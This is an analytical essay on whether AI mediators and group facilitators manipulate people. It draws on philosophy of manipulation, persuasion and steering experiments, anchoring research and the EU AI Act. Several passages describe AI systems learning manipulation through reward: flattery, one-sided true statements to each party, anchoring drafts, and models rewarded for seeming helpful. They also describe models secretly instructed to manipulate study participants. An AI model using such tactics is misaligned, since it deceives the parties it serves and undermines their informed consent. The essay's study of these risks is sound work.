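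The remaining accounts treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug would upset the doctor, and the patient takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Pressure explains nagging and emotional blackmail but not pure deception, and most proponents claim only that some manipulation works this way. Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, which fits the cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle proposes that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Others, such as Shlomo Cohen, think that no strict definition exists and that acts are manipulative to varying degrees.

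### A system that nobody told to manipulate

Philosophers mostly had human manipulators in mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition for machines might use:

- Incentive: the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
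- Covertness: the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: on balance, the person would have been better off without the action.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine incentives, intent, harm and covertness into a single definition, because each has problems. Training can reward manipulation without the system ever learning to manipulate. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would count accidental influence as manipulation. Judging harm means deciding which changes in a person are bad and comparing them with what would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. That division seems too neat, since people can notice nagging, resent it and give in while they still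 have other options.

The idea of an incentive explains how a mediator could come to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. Suppose a developer trains one to win acceptances. If $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the mediator sends message *m*, then training pushes up

$$J = \sum_m \pi(m)\, P(\text{both accept} \mid m)$$

by making the messages that lead to more acceptances more likely. If a plain summary settles 50 disputes in 100 and a flattering one settles 55, the mediator will learn to flatter. The formula contains the chance that Colin accepts but nothing about why he does. Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with diagrams of cause and effect: if a path runs from the system's action through a person's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. The same path also rewards clear explanations, but only to the extent that they work.

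A developer who never rewards settlements may run into a similar problem. Companies commonly train language models on human approval, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that a confident tone may win approval for wrong answers. Models also learn from novels and web pages in which people manipulate each other.

Whether to call this manipulation depends on how much intent the word requires. Noggle describes several options, from dropping the requirement of intent to speaking only of "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk's account, which suits the case best, holds that manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it shows people reasons to do what the manipulator wants. A mediator trained only on acceptances fits that description almost exactly, and its developer might too.

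A developer could also test a mediator for something close to intent. Carroll and colleagues cite work that defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. The developer could therefore retrain the mediator on simulated parties who dislike flattery. If the flattery disappears, the original mediator probably flattered people because it worked. Otherwise, it may just have been imitating its training text.

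### Judging the five acts

The table applies the four accounts to the five acts. "Reason" covers both the view that manipulation bypasses reason and the view that it makes reasoning worse.

| Act | Reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing the complaint | Doubtful: it calms Colin without argument | Yes, if he doesn't know about the rewording | Only if he misjudges Ruth's attitude | No |
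| Giving Ruth only her weak points | Not bypassed, but made worse | Yes: she can't see what is missing | Yes: true statements, false impression | Hardly |
| "Most people accept" | Weak evidence, so partly | No: the claim is in the open | Yes, if it is false or the cases differ | Yes |
| Flattering Colin | Yes | Only if he doesn't see through it | Yes, if the praise is inflated | Somewhat |
| Proposing a new trade | No | No | No | No |

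Mediators routinely reframe what people say, so an account of manipulation that rules out reframing is awkward. On the hidden-influence account, the reframing is manipulation if Colin takes the gentle sentence for Ruth's own words. A notice that the mediator rewords messages would largely meet that objection. On the trickery account, the answer depends on what Colin comes to believe. He learns something true, because Ruth does care about the light. But if he is deciding whether to let her into his garden every week, her contempt for him is relevant, and the mediator has hidden it. Cohen would avoid the difficulty by calling the reframing manipulation without blaming the mediator, because he counts many influences that ease social friction as manipulation and sees nothing wrong with them.

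The selective list of weak points is the most worrying of the five, because every sentence in it is true and a mediator can use it on both sides. Suppose Ruth could sue for the £800, has an even chance of winning, and would pay nothing to go to court. Her claim is then worth £400. At first, both neighbours are too confident. Ruth puts her chances at 70% and won't take less than £560, while Colin puts them at 30% and won't pay more than £240, so they can't agree. A balanced assessment would bring them both to £400. But suppose each hears only the weaknesses of their own case. Ruth's estimate of her chances falls to 30%, so she will take £240, and Colin's rises to 70%, so he will pay £560. Both will then accept any figure between £240 and £560.

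So the slanted conversations make a deal easier to reach than honest ones would, and they leave the mediator free to decide who does better out of it. A check for favouritism would find nothing, since the mediator treated Ruth and Colin alike. Neither the literal bypass account nor the pressure account captures the problem. The trickery account captures it best, because each neighbour ends up with a false belief about the strength of their case. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone tells a friend about real plane crashes to keep them off a plane.

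Whether the claim about what most people accept is manipulative depends on whether it is true. If it is true of similar disputes, it gives Colin some evidence that the terms are normal, though not that they suit him. Proponents of the pressure account could still object that the claim also pressures him through his wish to fit in. A widely used mediator could even make the claim true, because each person who accepts in response to it raises the figure the mediator quotes.

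Flattery counts as manipulation on most of the accounts, unless Colin sees through it. If he knows the app is flattering him, enjoys it and concedes anyway, nothing is hidden and he believes nothing false, so it could count as manipulation only on the reason and pressure accounts.

Only the new trade passes on every account, and even here how the mediator selects trades could be a problem. If the mediator has found three workable trades and shows the neighbours only the one they are likely to accept fastest, it has influenced them in a way they can't see. The first figure in a draft is similarly doubtful.

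Carroll and colleagues' features do not settle these disagreements. A mediator rewarded for acceptances has an incentive to do all five things, including the good one. Harm alone cannot decide the matter either. Colin may be glad that flattery got him out of a miserable quarrel, but Renzo would say that the mediator still imposed a goal on him, even though he shared it. Anne Barnhill's advice, which Noggle reports, is more practical. For many purposes, she suggests, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. For a mediator, this means asking separately whether its claims are true, whether it leaves out anything the party would want to know, whether it has created a disadvantage to refusing, and whether the party would still accept the change after learning how it came about.

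### May a mediator persuade at all?

Mediators disagree about how much influence they should have. On the facilitative view, a mediator should only help the parties reason, by asking questions, carrying messages and helping them think of options, without giving an opinion on who is right. On the evaluative view, a mediator may also assess the parties' positions, predict what a court would do and recommend terms. If Ruth asks whether she would win, a facilitative mediator asks what she could prove, while an evaluative one tells her that without a surveyor's report she would have an even chance at best.

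The main argument for restraint is that people trust a mediator. The American Bar Association reasons that people do not guard against a neutral lawyer-mediator as they would against an opponent, and this reasoning applies to true but one-sided statements as well as to lies. An AI mediator may also be wrong about the law, and one trained to get parties to accept settlements has an incentive to make every party's case look weak.

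However, the Model Standards call for informed choices, and Ruth cannot make one if the mediator knows her claim is strong and doesn't tell her. Silence also tends to favour whichever party has a lawyer. Some people go to a mediator because they want a frank opinion from somebody with no stake in the dispute.

The facilitative mediator also influences the parties, because it has to choose which question to ask first. It can tell Colin that he will keep ten metres of his tree or that he will lose two, just as a surgeon can quote a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Even if it gives both wordings, it must put one first. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices, argue that such framing is unavoidable and therefore not manipulative. Noggle replies that a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that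 doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

It seems sensible to let a mediator persuade people about facts but not persuade them to settle. A mediator may try to convince Ruth that a leaking drain can crack a path, if it gives her its reasons and is equally ready to tell her the strengths of her case. It should not try to convince her that £300 is enough, because that depends on what she wants. The Bar Association makes much the same distinction for lawyer-mediators.

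Carroll and colleagues think that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Ruth could likewise ask the mediator to argue with her as hard as it can, but her request would not bind Colin. Neither of them asks for this merely by agreeing to mediation, which is an agreement to accept help from a neutral party. Tricks such as misdirection can be acceptable in a game, but only because the players expect them, and people expect a mediator not to use them.

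Consent to an honest assessment doesn't extend to a slanted one, either. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so a mediator cannot justify misleading Colin by pointing out that he pressed "accept" at the end. For consent to cover persuasion, the parties would need to know at the start that the mediator may try to change their minds, on what subjects, and whether its developer trained it to get settlements. Learning about that training would probably make them the most cautious.

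### What makes conversational AI persuasive

In the largest experiments on the subject, researchers gave the AI a side to argue for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 UK adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies. Participants' final ratings were on average 9.4 points closer to the model's side than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

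The most effective strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-regarded methods, appealing to the listener's own moral values and the patient, sympathetic style called deep canvassing, did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between conditions.

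Persuasion is supposed to work by giving people facts, but as the models became more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. A fact-checking model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information and 78% under the other strategies. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate. By comparison, the average conversation had fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

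The inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Instructing one model to make things up increased its inaccurate claims but not its effect on people, and inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once Hackenburg and colleagues had allowed for the total number of claims. It seems more likely that models make more errors when they make more claims. A mediator could therefore mislead people without becoming more persuasive. These errors may be manipulation if the resulting belief only has to be faulty in fact, but not if the manipulator has to see it as faulty. Either way, persuasion in the good sense depends on people being able to assess the claims they receive, and someone who receives 22 claims in nine minutes cannot assess many of them.

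An honest mediator does not push one side, so the size of these effects is little guide to mediation. In one of the methods, the researchers trained a model to predict how far a reply would change a person's opinion, generated at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. But the Habermas Machine chooses among sixteen drafts in an uncomfortably similar way, except that it predicts how people will rank them. In open-source models, selecting replies for their persuasiveness increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy. Choosing drafts for their acceptability might also reduce accuracy, which developers could test by comparing the accuracy of chosen and rejected drafts.

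### Counting manipulation and measuring its effect

More recent experiments have looked for manipulation itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one option, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had been secretly instructed to win them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition, and in the other gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

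Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The 8.8% fits the argument about incentives, since a goal alone seems to have brought out some of these tactics. But no group talked to a model without a goal, so some of the 8.8% might reflect how the model ordinarily talks, or errors by the model that searched the conversations.

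On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. The version with manipulative instructions gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, but it did not change significantly more minds than the other version. On investments, the instructions helped the model strengthen views that people already held, but not reverse them. On supplements, they made reversals more common. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how well it persuades, and that the two should be measured separately.

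How far the parties' positions shift therefore does not indicate whether the mediator manipulated them. It also matters which tactics are on the list. Of the five acts in the tree dispute, only the claim about what most people accept is clearly on it. Flattery is missing, and so is the selective list of weak points. A judge who saw only Ruth's conversation could hardly detect that selectivity. They would need to know the facts of the case, or compare what the mediator told her with what it told Colin. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) avoids the need for a list of tactics by comparing AI's influence with the opinion changes that occur in deliberative polls.

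### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions all hold. Someone must have put the system on the market, put it into service or used it. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. These must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

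If Ruth and Colin lived in the EU, they would not have to prove that anybody meant to manipulate them, although the AI Act's word "purposefully" suggests they would. The Commission's non-binding guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues and accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its data or from training on human feedback, whatever its provider intended. Incidental manipulation does not count if the provider has taken proper precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed interpreting "purposefully" through incentive, intent and covertness, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes other ways to attribute an intention to a system, including through its designers' aims or the foreseeable effects of its use.

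The technique would be hard to prove because the evidence is in private conversations. Ruth has only her own messages, which are all true. Someone would have to read Colin's as well to see that the mediator had told each of them half of the story. In principle that could be enough. According to the guidelines, even accurate information may mislead under EU consumer law if its presentation distorts a decision.

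Causation is also hard to prove. Colin might have accepted two metres anyway, because he was tired of the quarrel. The guidelines make this somewhat easier, because authorities can ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the affected group and do not have to reconstruct Colin's own reasoning. They could use an experiment that compares mediators that differ only in whether they use the technique. The results of Akbulut and colleagues suggest that they would need such an experiment, because counting manipulative messages would not establish an effect. They would also have to show that the mediator went beyond "lawful persuasion", which the prohibition does not cover.

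Harm is probably the greatest obstacle to applying the ban. Colin has lost £300 and two metres of a sycamore, which will grow back. The guidelines consider how many people a system affects, but still require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A mediator that shifted £50 from one side to the other in a million small disputes might therefore escape the ban, although the total would be £50 million. In a divorce or a dismissal, the sums could easily be large enough. Even then, a party who settled for too little may have done better than they would have in court, so a finding of harm would depend on which outcome the settlement was compared with.

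A separate rule, Article 5(1)(b), prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Colin's grief for the wife who planted the tree is not on that list, so a mediator that exploited it would have to fall under the general ban. The prohibitions became enforceable in August 2025, but no authority had announced any action under them by early 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Consumer law may be easier to use against a company that runs a mediator, because a misleading practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. But it covers dealings between businesses and consumers, and a settlement between two neighbours may not count.

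## Anchoring by drafts and summaries

The two-metre figure in the mediator's first draft may have determined where Ruth and Colin settled. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and measures of agreement are poor at detecting it.

### Starting points and estimates

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, found that people often estimate an uncertain quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically too little, so different starting points lead to different estimates. In one demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who got 10 and 45 among people who got 65.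 The 55-point difference in starting points thus led to a 20-point difference in median estimates, about 36% as large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* disputes the idea that people adjust from the anchor and stop too soon. According to a rival account, selective accessibility, a number brings to mind the facts that fit it, so a buyer who sees a house listed at $750,000 notices the oak floors. If this is right, a high opening figure for Ruth's path would make both neighbours think about the sycamore's roots, and a low one about the drain.

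Anchoring is also strong in negotiations. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 people and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement. Ambitious first offers led to better terms but also to more breakdowns, and they left the other side feeling worse. In two further experiments, selective accessibility best explained counteroffers, while anger explained the breakdowns. The effects were smaller when the parties had several issues to settle.

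Opponents made those offers to each other. People are less on guard with a neutral mediator, so a figure it proposes may well anchor them with less risk of the talks breaking down, though this is an inference.

### How a mediator sets an anchor

The most obvious way for a mediator to anchor the parties is to propose the first number. AI mediators seem to make proposals readily. In Hale and Gratch's experiments, they suggested trade-offs far more often than human mediators did (averages of 0.38 and 0.07), and each suggestion could anchor the parties. But the AI mediators were also better at achieving mutual gains when the dispute left a lot of room for them, so forbidding a mediator to suggest anything would sacrifice some of that benefit.

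A first number can also settle a dispute without distorting anyone's judgement. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) pointed out that when two people have no obvious point of agreement, a mediator can create one with a "dramatic suggestion". A bystander who starts directing cars at a traffic jam has no authority, but drivers obey because even those who wait longest get away sooner than they would without direction. In the same way, Colin and Ruth may each accept £300 because they expect the other to accept it.

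Another way is to write the first draft, which everyone then edits. Besides fixing the numbers, the draft determines which subjects the settlement covers, and anyone who dislikes a clause has to ask for a change. Asking takes effort and may look obstructive, so clauses that people merely tolerate tend to survive. Ruth let "open to compromise" stand for this reason.

Research on human mediation offers some support for this. Cobb and Rifkin (1991) examined how people talk in mediation sessions and questioned whether mediators are neutral. According to Guinee's (2018) summary in *Power and Narrative in Groups and Meetings*, they found that the first story told tends to "colonize" later ones. The other party answers it instead of telling their own, and the outcome usually stays tied to it. An AI mediator that collects written accounts separately avoids the question of who speaks first, but its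 own draft becomes the first version that both sides read.

The least conspicuous way to favour one party is to repeat its proposal in a summary. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments on preserving open land from an invented focus group of five homeowners. Some students read one comment in favour, some read three by the same man, and some read the same three comments by three different people. On a scale from 1 to 7, they estimated the group's support at an average of 4.66 after one comment, 5.43 after three by one man and 6.22 after three by three people. So one man repeating himself had about half the effect of two more people agreeing with him. The pattern was the same among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken.

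In that experiment the speaker repeated his own opinion. When a mediator repeats someone else's, people might discount it as repetition, or they might take it more seriously because it comes from a neutral source. Human mediators have to restate positions too. Garcia (2019), in *Mediator Representation of Disputants' Positions*, notes that they must run the session while protecting the parties' autonomy and staying neutral.

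### Two fair figures, two settlements

In a simpler version of the dispute, Ruth and Colin are arguing only about the path, not the tree. Ruth asks for £800 and Colin offers nothing. She would accept as little as £200 and he would pay as much as £500, but neither knows the other's limit. A builder quotes £800 for a new path and £480 to repair the old one. The mediator proposes that they share the cost equally, which sounds fair, but half the cost would be £400 for a new path or £240 for the repair.

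Suppose too that without any proposal they would have haggled their way to £320, and that the mediator's figure *F* pulls them away from it as strongly as the wheel of fortune pulled people's estimates. They would then settle on

$$S = 0.64 \times 320 + 0.36 \times F$$

| Opening proposal | Agreed sum | Ruth gets above her minimum | Colin keeps below his maximum | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
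| Half of a new path, £400 | £349 | £149 | £151 | £0 |
| Half of a repair, £240 | £291 | £91 | £209 | £0 |

The two settlements are equally firm. Each leaves both neighbours better off than walking away, by £300 in total. In either case, a before-and-after survey would show the gap between the neighbours closing from £800 to nothing. But the choice of quote has moved £58 from one neighbour to the other, and neither can tell. Schelling compares a mediator to the white line down the middle of a road, which can stray a long way toward one side before the drivers on that side gain anything by ignoring it. The example shows how the shift can happen but doesn't establish its size, because the 36% comes from guesses about the United Nations.

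### Dividing real money among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a shift of roughly this kind in live groups. They had 879 participants, in groups of three, help divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three of the charities in each. In every round, people privately chose a split, discussed it by text chat for up to five minutes, and then privately chose again. The researchers told participants that groups with more agreement would have more influence on where the money went.

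In the first of two studies, 204 participants had a different model as facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. All three models had the same short instruction to help the group move toward consensus on an exact split. In the second study, 675 participants had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed different instructions in each. One version summarised the discussion and was instructed not to suggest allocations. The other, the "principles" version, stepped in when it detected a problem such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and was instructed not to lead, persuade or introduce ideas.

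The main outcome was the change in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second study, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles facilitator. The differences were not statistically significant. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but agreement rose less with the principles facilitator than with none.

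However, groups with a facilitator divided the money differently. After discussion, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. In the first study, groups with Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than unfacilitated groups did. That comparison is weaker because the first study had no unfacilitated groups, so the baseline must have come from elsewhere. Parisi and colleagues call these shifts "algorithmic steering". The sums were small, and the women's fund still received $838, slightly more than an equal one-ninth share.

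### Did restating proposals cause the shift?

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators often repeat and formalise an unusual proposal, which turns it into an anchor or makes it look more legitimate. In one group from the first study, a participant split the money equally between two animal charities and gave nothing to orphans, but said this could "definitely change". Another participant had given the orphans 20%. The facilitator, Gemini, mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five consecutive messages within 90 seconds. It asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Nobody did, and all three participants accepted 50/50/0.

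The example is vivid but not conclusive, because the group might have reached the same outcome anyway. All three participants had said they preferred animals, and the one who had left 20% for the orphans offered to go to 50/50 after the facilitator had mentioned that split only once.

In a different transcript, the facilitator, GPT-5 mini, supplied the numbers itself. It opened by offering three splits as "reasonable starting options", and the first participant to answer typed only "option b". It then kept averaging everyone's figures and asking people to accept the result. When one person accepted an average, the facilitator entered it into the next calculation as that person's own view, so its earlier proposal influenced its later one. It also counted one participant's figure for the rainforest charity as 40 when they had just written 20. This raised the charity's proposed share from 14%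 to 21%, and time ran out before anyone could object.

These transcripts come from the first study, but the shift away from the women's fund occurred in the second, where the facilitators had stricter instructions. The larger shift in that study came with the principles version, which mostly asked questions, rather than the version that summarised. This weakens the case that repetition in summaries caused the shift. Perhaps being asked for reasons made people think harder about which charity to support. In one group without a facilitator, a participant called the women's charity "too vague". If questions brought out more doubts like that, part of the shift could have come from reflection rather than anchoring.

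Parisi and colleagues also point out that the shifts were larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, and attribute this to the repetition of outliers. But chance alone would produce the same pattern, since averages of more variable numbers differ more from sample to sample.

### How solid is the steering result?

Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis was exploratory. They had planned the study around the agreement score and found the shifts while looking at how the money was distributed. In the second study, they made 18 comparisons, one for each pairing of two facilitators with nine charities, and they report no correction for testing so many. A standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003, and the result for the women's fund (p < 0.001) would still be significant.

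Grouping is a more serious problem. The researchers compared the two averages with Welch's t-test, which assumes that every observation is independent. Three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent, and the researchers report no adjustment for this either. If the test counted individuals, and the final choices of people in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, the true margin of error would be about 1.6 times as large as the test calculated. A p-value of exactly 0.001 would then become about 0.04, which is above the corrected threshold. The actual p-value may be far below 0.001, in which case the result could remain significant after both adjustments.

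Both facilitators shifted money away from the same charity, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers compared both with the same unfacilitated groups, so if those groups happened to like the women's fund, both facilitators would seem to have reduced its share. The comparison also used people's final choices, when a better test would have measured how far they moved from the split they had privately chosen before each discussion.

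Other features of the design limit how far the results apply. Without a facilitator, the median agreement score after discussion was 91.1 in the first round and 100 in the later rounds, which left little room for improvement. But a quarter of the unfacilitated groups finished at about 72 or lower, so a facilitator good at resolving disagreement could still have helped some of them. Participants also had only five minutes, were rewarded for agreeing and had no money of their own at stake, which may have made them unusually ready to accept whatever split was proposed. Neighbours arguing over their own money would probably resist more.

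Groups may benefit more from a facilitator when their question has a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with one correct answer, which they could identify only by pooling facts that each member held privately. In the facilitated groups, a language model that was not given the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives. The share of groups in which everyone chose the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. Part of this rise may reflect a greater tendency to agree, because facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Still, their agreement could be checked against a correct answer, whereas the charity task and the question of how much Colin should pay have none.

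### What the agreement score measured

The charity experiments support only the narrow conclusion that the agreement score did not reflect a change in what people agreed on. They do not show that facilitators never help groups to agree, or that the models preferred certain charities.

The reason lies in the score itself, which is a rescaled version of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

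Here $D_o$ measures how much members disagree about each charity's share, and $D_e$ measures how much any two shares in the group's answers differ, regardless of charity. Neither number would change if every member swapped the shares of the same two charities, so a group that gives half its money to women's rights can have the same score as one that gives half to the oceans.

The score does respond oddly to one aspect of the content, which is how lopsided the splits are. Suppose one group's members choose 45/25/30, 40/30/30 and 35/35/30, and another's choose 65/35/0, 60/40/0 and 55/45/0. The members are equally far apart in both groups, but the first group scores 67 and the second 98. Lopsided splits make $D_e$ larger, so the same disagreement counts for less. Groups that dropped a charity would therefore tend to look more united, and would have had more influence on the payout. This quirk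 doesn't explain the lack of an effect on agreement, because the conditions also had similar results when Parisi and colleagues used the plain distance between people's splits.

### Feeling included

Significantly more participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator than chance would predict. Those who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having none. People who favoured the summarising version most often mentioned its recaps as a reason (141 comments), while those who favoured the principles version most often mentioned its questions (134). Inclusivity came second in both groups, with 90 and 106 comments, and was the most common reason only when the groups were combined.

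But the facilitators did not make participation more equal. The researchers measured inequality by the variance in how many messages each group member sent. It was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising version and 2.14 with the principles version, which are too close to count as different, even though the principles version chose 251 times to invite quiet members to speak. Groups also sent slightly fewer messages of their own with a facilitator, 14 per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call the contrast between these counts and people's comments an "illusion of inclusion".

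"Illusion" may be too strong, because a person who sends one message and sees it fairly reflected in a summary has been included in a way that message counts do not measure. Yet ratings taken straight after each round do not show an improvement either. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I felt heard and understood" averaged 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The paper also states that participants reported greater trust in the process in the conditions with steering, but its published questionnaire has no question about trust. The finding that people preferred having a facilitator is much better supported.

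This preference could influence which models companies build. Parisi and colleagues point out that training and selecting models by individual users' preferences may reward a facilitator for feeling helpful to a group even if it doesn't improve the outcome. The first study may be an example. Participants preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Claude Haiku, and rated Haiku much lower for making the discussion productive (3.1 against 4.2 and 4.1). Yet agreement rose by 27.9 points with Haiku and 17.3 with GPT-5 mini, although some of that difference may be chance. The two preferred models also wrote most of the words in their conversations (82% for Gemini and 85% for GPT-5 mini), so a developer who followed people's preferences would be choosing the models with the most opportunities to anchor them.

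### Is an accidental anchor manipulation?

Nobody told the facilitators to take money from the women's fund, and their instructions in the second study partly guarded against it. Steering means having a measurable effect on the direction of the outcome, whether or not anyone intends it. Whether it is also manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one uses. An honest figure with a stated reason involves no trick and little pressure. The case is harder to judge on the hidden-influence account, because Ruth can see the number but not how strongly it influences her. Telling her about that influence might not be enough, since the people in the wheel experiment were influenced by the number even though they had watched the wheel produce it.

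It seems more sensible to blame a developer for how it responds to an anchor than for the anchor itself. A first draft that happens to favour Colin is an accident. But if the developer finds that its drafts regularly favour the party who is asked to pay, and leaves the drafts unchanged because they settle more disputes, it shows at least the kind of carelessness that Klenk counts as manipulation.

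One reply is that every mediator, human or AI, must start somewhere. If Ruth and Colin would otherwise haggle for months, a slightly lopsided proposal may leave them both better off than no proposal, just as the bystander at the traffic jam leaves the drivers better off. Refusing to propose anything isn't neutral either, because it lets whichever neighbour names a number first set the anchor.

As with framing, a mediator has to choose some anchor, but that does not make every choice acceptable. Human mediators have different habits, so their anchors may partly cancel out across many disputes. But if one AI model handles a hundred thousand disputes and always starts from the cheaper quote, the people who are owed money lose a little nearly every time.

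Some precautions take little effort. Guinee passes on the advice to have people write down their own versions before anyone frames the discussion. This gives them something to compare a draft with, although the participants in the charity experiments had all recorded their own split first and the allocation of money still shifted. A mediator can state each party's proposal the same number of times, and show two defensible opening figures with the reasons for each. It can also, as Schelling describes, compare the parties' private offers and tell them only whether these are compatible. If Ruth's minimum is below Colin's maximum, they learn that a deal is possible before anyone has named a price. They would still need a figure, which the mediator could pick at random from those with a good reason behind them. Each pair of neighbours would still be just as anchored, but the anchor would not favour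 the same side in every dispute.

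## Disagreement that is hidden or left out

An anchor changes what people agree to, but an agreement can also mislead because someone hasn't really agreed, or because the text leaves out the point they disagree on. When Ruth typed "two" while still wanting six, her answer looked the same as one from a neighbour who had changed her mind.

### Four kinds of acceptance

Ruth's acceptance could mean any of the following, depending on what she thinks and what the terms say.

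| | What the terms say | What the neighbours think |
|---|---|---|
| A changed mind | Colin will take two metres off the tree | Ruth now believes that two metres is enough |
| Compliance | Colin will take two metres off the tree | Ruth still wants six but has stopped saying so |
| A vague text | Colin will keep the tree at a reasonable height | Ruth expects six metres off, Colin expects none |
| An agreement that leaves reasons open | Colin will pay £300 by 1 June | Ruth blames the roots for the cracks, Colin blames the drain |

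Psychologists call it compliance when people go along in public but disagree in private, and acceptance when they come to hold the view themselves. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Students judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but those who heard the group gave its wrong answer about 37% of the time. Some told Asch afterwards that they thought the group must be right, and others that they hadn't wanted to stand out. If just one actor gave the correct answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that level.

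In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two motives. Informational influence means treating other people's answers as evidence, and normative influence means wanting to meet their expectations. In their version of Asch's experiment, people who answered anonymously from behind partitions made fewer errors than people who sat face to face, though they still made some. Offering a prize to the most accurate groups increased errors, presumably because people didn't want to let their group down. The charity experiments went further and rewarded agreement itself.

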